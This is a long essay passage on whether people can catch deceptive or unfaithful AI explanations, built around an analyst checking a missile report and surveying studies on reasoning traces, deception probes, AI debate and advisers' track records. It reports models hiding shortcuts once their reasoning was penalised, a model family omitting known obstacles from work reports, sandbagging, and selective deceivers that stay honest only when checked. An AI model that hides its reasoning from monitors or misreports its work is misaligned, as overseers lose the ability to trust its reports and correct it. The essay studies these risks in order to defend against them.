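If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

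In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. This was one small run with one comparison, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Still, leaving out the mention of a shortcut satisfies a penalty on the text as well as changing the behaviour would, and it may be easier to learn.

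An intelligence unit could put the same pressure on its own system. Suppose analysts score traces as well as reports, and reasonably mark down any trace that says "the commander expects a missile unit, so that is the safer answer". If the developer trains on those scores, the system can learn to omit that sentence while still deferring to the commander. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can therefore make it less honest and remove the evidence analysts most need to detect the deference.

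*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead rewards a model for writing reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. In one example, the model answers "yes" to a question about someone's behaviour, but "no" once the user expresses an opinion. Before the training, its reasoning doesn't mention the opinion. Afterwards, the model argues for "yes", writes that it is deferring to the user, and answers "no".

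A missile report written that way would be embarrassing to read but very useful. The method checks the reasoning against the model's behaviour, so a smooth but false explanation isn't rewarded if it leads to wrong predictions. However, the researchers chose this example, and such training can't be expected to expose influences that the altered questions never vary.

### What a displayed trace does for its reader

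Even a faithful reasoning trace helps only if people can use it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment where 559 people worked on ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Everyone had to consult an AI at least once per problem. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw its full reasoning trace and could then press a button to see the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning and the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got exactly five right.

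| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The summary trace raised trust but left scores unchanged. People who saw the full trace solved fewer problems, but thought they had done just as well as everyone else. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of trace would improve scores.

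The poor result for full traces is hard to interpret. GPT-5 offers only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. The two models scored equally on the ten problems, but their explanations may have differed in clarity, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to get the answer. The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5.

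Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. In all three groups, a correct answer had a higher rating than an incorrect one only about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Seeing the reasoning didn't change this significantly. The study didn't test whether the traces were faithful, but people who can barely tell which of their own answers are right are unlikely to notice that a trace has left something out.

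Readers may prefer a less direct record of the system's reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated one of four kinds of text: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by a separate algorithm. Participants rated the algorithm's tidy reasoning highest, including for faithfulness, followed by the summaries and later explanations, and then the raw traces. Readers can't tell from a text whether it is faithful, so these ratings probably reflect how orderly the reasoning looked. A vendor that used such ratings to choose what to display would replace the system's actual trace with something neater.

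### Reading the model's internal activations

Some tools bypass the text. As a language model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that reads these numbers and estimates some property of what the larger model is doing, such as whether it is lying. (Older feature-marking tools such as GradCAM also bypass the text, but people can manipulate their output.)

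To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples where they know which answers are honest. They might instruct a model to answer some questions truthfully and to lie on others. They record its activations at a chosen layer of the network each time, label them "honest" or "deceptive", and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A common choice is logistic regression:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

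Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The expression w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of −1, w·h + b would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the score would be about 0.73. Real probes use many more activations, but the output is still one number between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose the score at which a report counts as suspicious.

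A probe might help the analyst tell a lie from a mistake, even if both produced the same report word for word. If the system has honestly misread the bridge-laying trucks, its activations should look like those recorded during other honest answers. If it has identified the trucks correctly and written "missile unit" anyway, its activations may look like those recorded during known lies.

Whether this works depends on how well a probe transfers to situations unlike its training examples. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography and tested it on science and history, where it separated lies from honest answers perfectly (an AUC of 1). But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that template rather than deception. If so, it could miss lies told to an analyst, which wouldn't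 follow the template.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses a harder test. It trains probes on role-played deception, then tests them on three unfamiliar sets of examples, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The paper notes that probes that look strong on familiar data are sometimes unreliable on new data, and calls this unacceptable for monitoring harmful interactions. It proposes finding the main directions in which the training activations vary and restricting the probe to those less likely to reflect quirks of the role-play.

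If a probe transfers poorly to a new setting, its warnings would become useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are deceptive. A probe that flags 95% of the deceptive reports and 1% of the honest ones raises 104 alarms, of which 95 are correct. If it flags 60% of the deceptive reports and 20% of the honest ones in a new setting, it raises 240 alarms, of which 180 are false. These rates are invented. An agency would have to measure the real ones on intelligence reports with known answers, which are scarce.

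A probe for lying may also miss some explanations that count as deceptive here. If training taught a system to invent call signs because analysts rate them highly, the system may have no internal state that resembles a lie told on instruction. And if a developer trained the system to keep the probe's score low, its activations could change while the deception continued, much as the model in Google's training run kept taking shortcuts but left more of them unmentioned.

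A probe's score depends on activations that have to be recorded while the original system is running. The analyst can't recover them from the text of the report, however carefully they read it. Pasting the report into another language model would only produce that model's activations as it reads, not the first model's as it wrote. If the model's weights are downloadable, the agency can record the activations itself. If the agency can reach the system only over the internet, it depends on the vendor to record them.

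## What the explanation leaves out, and whether an opposing case reveals it

An explanation can be faithful, well argued and true in every sentence and still mislead the analyst by leaving something out. The missile report would do this if it didn't mention the bridge sections visible on the trucks.

### Misleading with true statements

Leaving out one fact can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking that a missile unit and a bridge-laying company are equally likely. The axle count and spacing are each twice as likely if the vehicles are a missile unit, and the call sign is three times as likely. If the three clues are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 to 1 in favour of a missile unit, a probability of 92%. Now suppose the explanation left out visible bridge sections, which are 60 times as likely with a bridge-laying company. Adding them changes the odds to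 12 to 60, and the probability of a missile unit falls to 17%. These figures are invented, but they show why checking the three stated reasons wouldn't help, because all three would pass.

A report can also mislead through the comparison it makes. It might explain that the vehicles are a missile unit rather than a logging convoy because loggers don't drive six-axle vehicles, keep that spacing or use military call signs. All of this may be true, but it rules out a reading that nobody was considering, and the report never mentions the bridge-laying trucks.

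The report can also obscure the observation that matters by including everything. If it lists 200 observations and the one about the bridge sections is number 137, an analyst who has time to read ten at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. Asking for more detail protects against omission but makes this kind of overload easier, and asking for brevity does the reverse.

### The route advisers

Masters and colleagues' experiment with self-serving route advisers included a version of each technique. Participants saw a map with several routes between two points, which gave each route's travel time but nothing else about the roads. They picked a route, an adviser recommended one that suited its owner (typically a longer one), and then they picked again. At the end, participants chose which adviser, if any, to install in their car.

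| Adviser | What its explanation did | How often people switched route | Share who chose to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Discussed route planning at length, truthfully and in general terms | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | Compared its route only with longer, slower ones | Over 43% | 38% |
| Sociable | Flattered the driver's taste | 18% | 4% |
| Statistical | Gave general formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |

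Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. The exhaustive and contrastive advisers misled people most, and 39 participants wanted to install one of them. Only five chose the flattering adviser or the one that used formulas, and six wanted no adviser.

The researchers didn't ask people which advisers they suspected, so the installation choice is the closest available measure of suspicion. It probably also reflects how much people liked the advisers and how useful they seemed. Still, people mostly turned down the two advisers that had misled them least. Flattery about one's "refined sensibilities" is easy to notice in a message about roads. The contrastive adviser misled people by leaving out the faster routes, which a reader could have noticed only by going back to the map.

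The map showed the travel times throughout, so people gave up a choice they could have defended with the information in front of them. Some may have had a sensible reason, since a driver could assume that navigation software has traffic data the map doesn't show. But an analyst is in a worse position than these drivers, because the analyst has no list of the readings that the report left out.

The plain adviser, which gave no explicit explanation, persuaded people only 10.7% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the adviser also listed the routes in a table ranked by speed, which would have shown readers that the recommended route wasn't the fastest. The adviser may have been less persuasive because it made no argument, because it showed the full comparison, or both. Masters and colleagues suggest that designers present only relevant information and help people make comparisons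 for themselves, and that systems supply the full data behind a decision on demand.

### Obstacles missing from a work report

The route advisers misled people because researchers built them to, but language models also leave things out in ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's safety summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This happened in two tests, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the obstacles were things that had blocked the work, such as a missing file.

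An omission like this could do a lot of damage in an intelligence report. Suppose the analyst asks the system to compare the clearing with last month's images, but the file is missing. The system searches what it has and writes that it found no sign of earlier activity. That is true, but only because it had no earlier images to check. An analyst who knew the file was missing would ignore the sentence, but one who didn't might conclude that the vehicles had just arrived.

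OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The omissions count as deceptive if training rewarded the models for making unfinished work look finished, but not if the models merely picked up a habit of writing short summaries.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. This simple remedy suggests that at least some of the omissions came from what the models treated as worth reporting. An agency could similarly require every report to list missing files, failed searches and sources the system couldn't open. But someone has to anticipate each kind of omission, and "mention anything that blocked your work" wouldn't cover bridge sections that the system saw but left out. An operator who wants the omission can also leave out the instruction.

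### Asking for the case against

A more general remedy is to ask for the best argument against the advice. The analyst doesn't need to know what the explanation left out, because the opposing case should supply it. Palod and colleagues tested this on people in roughly the analyst's position, who knew enough to understand the reasons but not enough to check the answer.

The researchers recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in maths, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for the other four. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and what they saw alongside the answer varied by group:

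| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well (d′ = 0.57) as those who saw the two-sided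 explanation (d′ = 0.54), and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The group that saw no explanation had the lowest d′ (0.16).

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters to an analyst. But the advantage over no explanation was about seven judgments in a hundred. Even if every judgment were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten. The study is a reason to test opposing cases on more people, but it can't settle whether they work.

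Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments highest, finding them helpful in 83% of responses, even though a different model had written them after the answer was given. They rated the raw traces, which the answering model had produced before its answer, lowest, at 56.5%.

People relied heavily on whether a trace felt helpful. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that the answer was right about 55% and 44% of the time in those cases, so feeling helped was a sign of a correct answer, but a much weaker one than people assumed. When they saw arguments on both sides, their acceptance depended less on this feeling, and the rates were 60% and 51%.

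The benefit also seems to depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, those who saw a two-sided explanation judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem at all, the figures were 57% and 47%, and those who saw the full trace did slightly better, at 59%. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that weighing two arguments would take some knowledge of the subject.

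### Why a false claim should be easier to attack

In this study one model wrote both sides of the case. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a powerful but untrusted model instead argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides which one wins. Proponents hope that the copy arguing for the true answer will have an advantage, because a false claim is easier to attack than to defend.

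Suppose one debater gives 20 statements to support the claim that the vehicles are a missile unit, when they are really bridge-laying trucks. If the statements seem to prove this false conclusion, the case must contain a fault, such as an invented intercept, a step that doesn't follow or a missing fact. The opponent only has to find one fault and point the judge to it. If each statement takes half an hour to check, the judge would need ten hours to check the whole case but only half an hour for the disputed part. The debater making the false claim has to be ready to defend all 20 statements, without knowing which one the opponent will pick.

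The opponent could lie too. If it invents bridge sections on a real launcher, the other debater can direct the judge to that part of the image, which shows none. The debate then reduces a long argument that the judge couldn't assess as a whole to a small dispute that the judge can settle. In the maze experiment, a false route similarly had to cross a wall somewhere, but here a rival has an incentive to find the error.

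This reasoning works best for claims that amount to a proof. Most intelligence reports rest on true but inconclusive clues, so a capable opponent can raise fair objections even to a correct report. For example, six axles don't prove that a vehicle is a launcher. The judge then has to decide whose objections are more serious, which is much harder than checking whether an objection is false.

Experiments on debate are encouraging, but limited by what researchers compared it with. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debate beat "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser does no better than chance. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a harder comparison, called open consultancy, in which the adviser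 chooses which answer to defend. A good model usually chooses correctly, so simply believing it works well, and both Kenton's team and Recchia's found this hard to beat reliably. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which debate or a similar method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

Open consultancy is the right comparison for an adviser that is honest but occasionally mistaken. Ordinary consultancy is arguably a better comparison for an adviser that may be deceptive, because it includes cases where the adviser deliberately argues for a falsehood. Debate's success against ordinary consultancy is therefore relevant to deception. But in those experiments, whenever one debater defended the wrong answer, the other always defended the right one.

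### What happened when people had help

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with simpler forms of help. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. All could question the language model GPT-3.5, and half also saw its arguments for each answer. People who saw both arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model and 75% for the model alone. Seeing both arguments may have helped a little, but not enough to make people a useful check on the model.

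The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions in the same four fields. They were told that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research on its answer.

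The guided group got 73% right and the others got 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all of them would have done at least as well as people who spent about 16 hours checking.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than right ones, so the research was of some use, but guidance didn't improve it. The guided group moved as far towards wrong answers as the unguided group, and slightly less far towards right ones.

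Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Many treated the failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Finding no contradiction should be more reassuring when the search was likely to find one if it existed. Suppose a quarter of answers are wrong, and 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Finding none should then lower the chance of an error only from 25% to about 22%.

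An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had looked more promising because people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts from the part of the study that tested factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers and 5.6 in those that led to incorrect ones, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking did any harm, but it does suggest that people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on everything else.

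People who use that strategy can score well with an honest adviser, but it doesn't protect them from a deceptive one, because they defer on the questions where they couldn't recognise a lie.

### Where the opposing case breaks down

An opponent can reveal an omission only if it has noticed what is missing. Suppose two systems each overlook bridge sections in 30% of images. If their errors are independent, both will miss the sections in only 9% of images. If the systems are copies of each other, both may miss the sections in nearly 30% of images, and in those cases neither side in the debate will mention the fact that matters.

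Recchia and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in GPT-4's guidance. They showed experts the 12 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, along with its suggestions for research. The experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every set contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way to tell which suggestions were useful. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well make better suggestions, although one trained to mislead might make worse ones that look just as good.

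Deception is even easier when the deceiver writes both sides. The contrastive route adviser presented alternatives to its own route, but it chose slow ones that were easy to beat. Similarly, a deceiver writing a missile report could add an "Arguments against" section that raises and dismisses the logging convoy but omits the bridge-laying trucks. The section would make the report look more candid. A useful opponent must therefore compete to win, as debaters do, and must be able to see the original images, since it can't restore what the report left out by reading the report alone.

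Even an honest and well-informed opponent may lose if the judge can't follow the dispute. Bridge sections are easy to point out in a photograph, but if the argument comes down to whether a radar reflection fits one chassis or another, an analyst without radar training may side with the debater who sounds more expert. Debate is supposed to avoid this by narrowing the dispute to something the judge can check. But Recchia's participants often couldn't settle a question of surgery or evidence law with 20 minutes of research, and some disagreements about a clearing can't be settled from any source the analyst has.

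Showing the two cases in side-by-side columns can also mislead an analyst by suggesting that the question is evenly balanced. A language model can argue plausibly against almost any report, so the analyst learns nothing from the mere existence of an opposing case. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers less often than people who saw only the argument in favour, by 11 points, but they also accepted right answers less often, by about 6 points.

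Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the study, half of the answers were wrong, so the opposing case prevented more errors than it caused. If the same rates applied to 1,000 reports, of which 900 were right, the opposing case would lead analysts to reject about 11 more wrong reports and about 57 more right ones. That might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong report could start a missile strike and rejecting a right one only meant another satellite pass.

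Analysts could reduce that drawback by using the opposing case to decide what to check, instead of comparing it with the report as a piece of writing. They can check "There are bridge sections on the three northernmost vehicles" against the original image in a minute, but "The evidence is open to other interpretations" applies to almost any report and gives them nothing to look up.

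## Learning from an adviser's track record

An analyst who can't judge a single report may still be able to judge the system that writes them. If other units later visit some of the clearings and find that the system was right about 19 of the last 20, the analyst could rely on that record without knowing anything about axles. This works only if people learn from the outcomes they see and those outcomes are representative of the rest.

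### Five conversations with one adviser

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from outcomes. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. After each conversation, participants could change their own answer. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

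The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
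| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rows differ partly because the experiments used different kinds of final questions. In the first two experiments, participants had been unsure of their answers. In the third, they had been very sure and right, so the adviser always argued for something false. In the fourth, they had been very sure but were wrong half the time.

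Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. With feedback, people followed the reliable adviser much more than the unreliable one.

The adviser with the perfect record was now arguing for a wrong answer, and 67% of participants who had received feedback gave up a correct answer to follow it, compared with 38% of those who had received none. The paper doesn't test this difference directly, and each group had only about 40 to 60 people. Still, the difference suggests that feedback protected people from an adviser that had misled them all along, but made them more vulnerable to one that began misleading them later.

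Feedback also did not stop some people from following an adviser they knew to be poor. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

### People, machines and one-line hints

Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, the AI already won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A perfect record could add little to that, so feedback mainly reduced trust in advisers that got things wrong. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that advisers'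 reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

Being right barely raised human advisers' reliability ratings, but it did raise the AIs' ratings, even though participants estimated that reliable humans and reliable AIs had made errors about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers' explanations may have undermined their correct answers. When defending a true answer, human advisers made a false statement, such as that helium lets a balloon defy gravity, in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. If this is the reason, the quality of an explanation affects how much credit an adviser gets for the same record, and a fluent deceiver could build a reputation faster than an honest expert who explains things badly.

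The one-line hints, which gave an answer with no reasons, persuaded 17% of people in the third experiment, compared with 42% for conversations. Yet a good record seemed to help hints about as much as it helped conversations, at least on the researchers' main measure. People may simply have learned how often the adviser was right, as they would with any source of answers, and the arguments may also have made conversations more persuasive.

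### Why true claims had so little advantage

If good reasons came mainly with true claims, an adviser should persuade more people when it is right. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the AI persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that wasn't significant.

Jones and colleagues then combined the first and last conversations from all the experiments, leaving out those where the adviser's record could explain the result. Among people who disagreed with the AI, 81% changed their minds to agree with it when it argued for the truth, and 71% did when it argued for a falsehood. That is a d′ of about 0.3, not much better than the 0.24 for people judging human liars.

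Most of that advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers' model implies that the truth was about one percentage point more persuasive than a falsehood for someone 50% sure of their answer, but about 17 points more persuasive for someone 90% sure. Confident people were much harder than others to talk out of a right answer, but only slightly harder to correct when they were wrong.

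Confident people who saw only hints showed no such advantage, so the conversation must have helped. Perhaps people who knew most of the answer could find the fault in the adviser's reasons. If so, explanation quality is a useful cue mainly for people who already know most of the answer and so need the cue least. People can't rely on feeling sure either, since participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

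The AI advisers made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations where they defended a false answer, and in 7% of those where they defended a true one. Recognising a false statement could therefore have helped participants judge the answer, since it had a likelihood ratio of about 13. But the researchers excluded participants who looked things up, because they wanted to know how people manage without outside help.

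Another clue, which needed no outside facts, was that the AI sometimes abandoned its assigned position partway through a conversation. This happened in 8% of conversations where the position was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true, so it is a very strong warning sign, but a rare one. It also disappeared with a newer model. The researchers used GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. On the questions they kept for the fourth, GPT-4.5 had abandoned its position 4.6% of the time when defending false answers, while GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations.

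Even when people rejected an adviser's false claims, they didn't trust the adviser less afterward. In the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the AI accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones during the first four conversations. By the fifth, the adviser that had made only false claims was still as persuasive as the other adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An analyst could likewise reject several bad reports and still trust the next one as much as before, because nobody confirmed that the rejected ones were bad.

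### Flattery, effort and motive

The researchers used a language model to label all 3,563 conversations. When the AI flattered a participant in its opening message, its odds of winning over someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

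People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. The adviser's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait, which is a small effect. People who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. A willingness to work through the argument may therefore help more than a background in the subject.

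Participants also couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had met the always-wrong AI rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. It had in fact been instructed to mislead them. Participants had learned from four confirmed failures that the advice was bad, but a record of right and wrong answers gives little evidence of motive.

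These experiments took place in one sitting, and participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. People might learn more if they worked with a system for months, or if a mistake could kill someone.

### When people learned without feedback

Earlier experiments had given more hopeful results. In judge-adviser research, a person answers a question, hears an adviser's answer and can then revise their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) briefly showed people two boxes and asked which contained more dots. Four virtual advisers took turns to help. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants who never learned whether individual answers were correct still gave more weight to the more accurate advisers across 500 rounds. The difference in the trust they reported wasn't statistically significant.

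They could do this because people who are usually right tend to agree with each other. If there are two options and errors are independent:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the person's own accuracy and b is the adviser's. The participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would agree with an 80% accurate adviser in 62.6% of rounds and with a 60% accurate one in 54.2%. People can learn more from the comparison if they also consider how confident they are. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer has good reason to trust an adviser less for disagreeing, while someone who is 55% sure has hardly any.

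Jones and colleagues' design removed both clues. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered exactly two correctly. With a = 0.5, the formula gives an agreement rate of 50% for every adviser, good or bad. They also chose wrong answers that participants had been very sure of, so weighting by confidence didn't help either.

The number of encounters matters too. Participants in the dots experiment met each adviser 100 times, compared with four conversations before the final test here. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose between two advisers after a trial period. After 60 rounds of the dots task with each adviser and no feedback, people chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. After 15 rounds of questions about historical dates, they chose the more accurate one 45% of the time, no better than chance.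 Participants were right about only 59% of the dates, so over 15 rounds the accurate adviser would have agreed with them, on average, only about 0.5 more times than the other adviser. With feedback, people chose the more accurate adviser 67% of the time.

The form of the advice may also have mattered. Jones and colleagues report that Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants, who had to date historical events, also adapted without feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, but a two-choice question leaves no room for such an absurd answer, and a fluent argument can make the wrong choice sound reasonable.

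Agreement is a poor guide to an adviser's accuracy when the adviser shares the person's errors. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung included one adviser that was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, and another that was right 80% of the time but agreed 60% of the time. Without feedback, people's reported trust followed agreement rather than accuracy. The adviser that agreed more often was slightly more likely to agree when the participant was wrong than when the participant was right, so its agreement was weak evidence of an error.

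An analyst and an AI system that study the same images can easily share errors, and a deceiver can agree with the analyst on purpose. Feedback helps people choose an accurate adviser over an agreeable one. When Jaquiery and Yeung let people choose between the two, those without feedback were evenly split, while those who had received feedback chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

### An adviser that is honest only when checked

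In all of these experiments, the advisers followed their assigned pattern whether or not anyone would learn the answer. A deceiver can choose to lie only when no one is likely to learn it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone with uncertain motives can become credible through reliable behaviour, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a game of this kind over 20 rounds, with the fifth worth more than the others. Some senders always told the truth, while others had interests opposed to the receiver's. After every round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. About a quarter of the time, senders with opposed interests told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth. This strategy earned more on average than the others observed. Most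 receivers who had seen no earlier lie showed no caution in the fifth round.

Those receivers found out about the lie afterwards, but a deceiver who lies only where nobody will ever find out leaves no evidence of it in the record. If honest and deceptive systems are both right 95% of the time when somebody is going to check, the likelihood ratio of a correct answer is 95 ÷ 95 = 1. An analyst who starts with a 10% suspicion of deception should still have a 10% suspicion after a thousand correct answers.

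A careless deceiver, by contrast, lies in a fifth of its reports at random and is otherwise as accurate as an honest system. It is right 76% of the time, compared with 95% for the honest system, so each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 76 ÷ 95 = 0.8. After 20 correct answers in a row, the combined ratio is 0.8^20, or about 0.012, and the analyst's suspicion should fall from 10% to roughly 0.1%. The same 20 answers would be no evidence against the selective deceiver.

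Human experts seem to respond to checking in this selective way. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) studied experts' announcements to investors, who could expose some lies afterwards but not others. When experts had a reputation to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Training could produce the same pattern in an AI system, without the system planning it, if developers can penalise only the false claims they can check. An AI system could also deceive more actively. *Learning to Lie* (ICLR 2026) reports that an adversarial AI assistant can model how its human teammates' trust changes and exploit that trust to harm the team's decisions.

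### Checks that the adviser can't foresee

A record of checked reports is informative about the unchecked ones if the system can't tell which reports will be checked. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose the checks at random after the system has filed its reports. For example, an agency could draw one filed report in ten by lot and send a drone to each of those clearings. If the system lied in 3% of its reports, 100 such checks would find no lie only about 5% of the time, so 100 clean results would be good evidence that it lies less often than that.

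Random checks can still miss a deceiver that saves its lies for important decisions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports could lead to a missile strike. A random sample of 100 would include only about five of them. Even if the system lied in 45% of those 50 reports, checking five would reveal no lies about one time in 20. The agency should therefore check a larger share of the high-stakes reports and keep a separate record for them.

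The way people act on advice also affects what they can learn from it. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, model an expert whose reputation affects how hard others work to carry out the advice, which changes how much the outcome reveals about the expert. Something similar would happen if patrols visited only the clearings that the system had labelled "missile unit". They would discover when that label was wrong, but they would not find launchers that the system had labelled as trucks. To catch those errors too, the random draw has to include reports that nobody planned to act on.

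The reports also need to contain statements that a visit can contradict, such as "six launchers" rather than "activity consistent with a missile unit".

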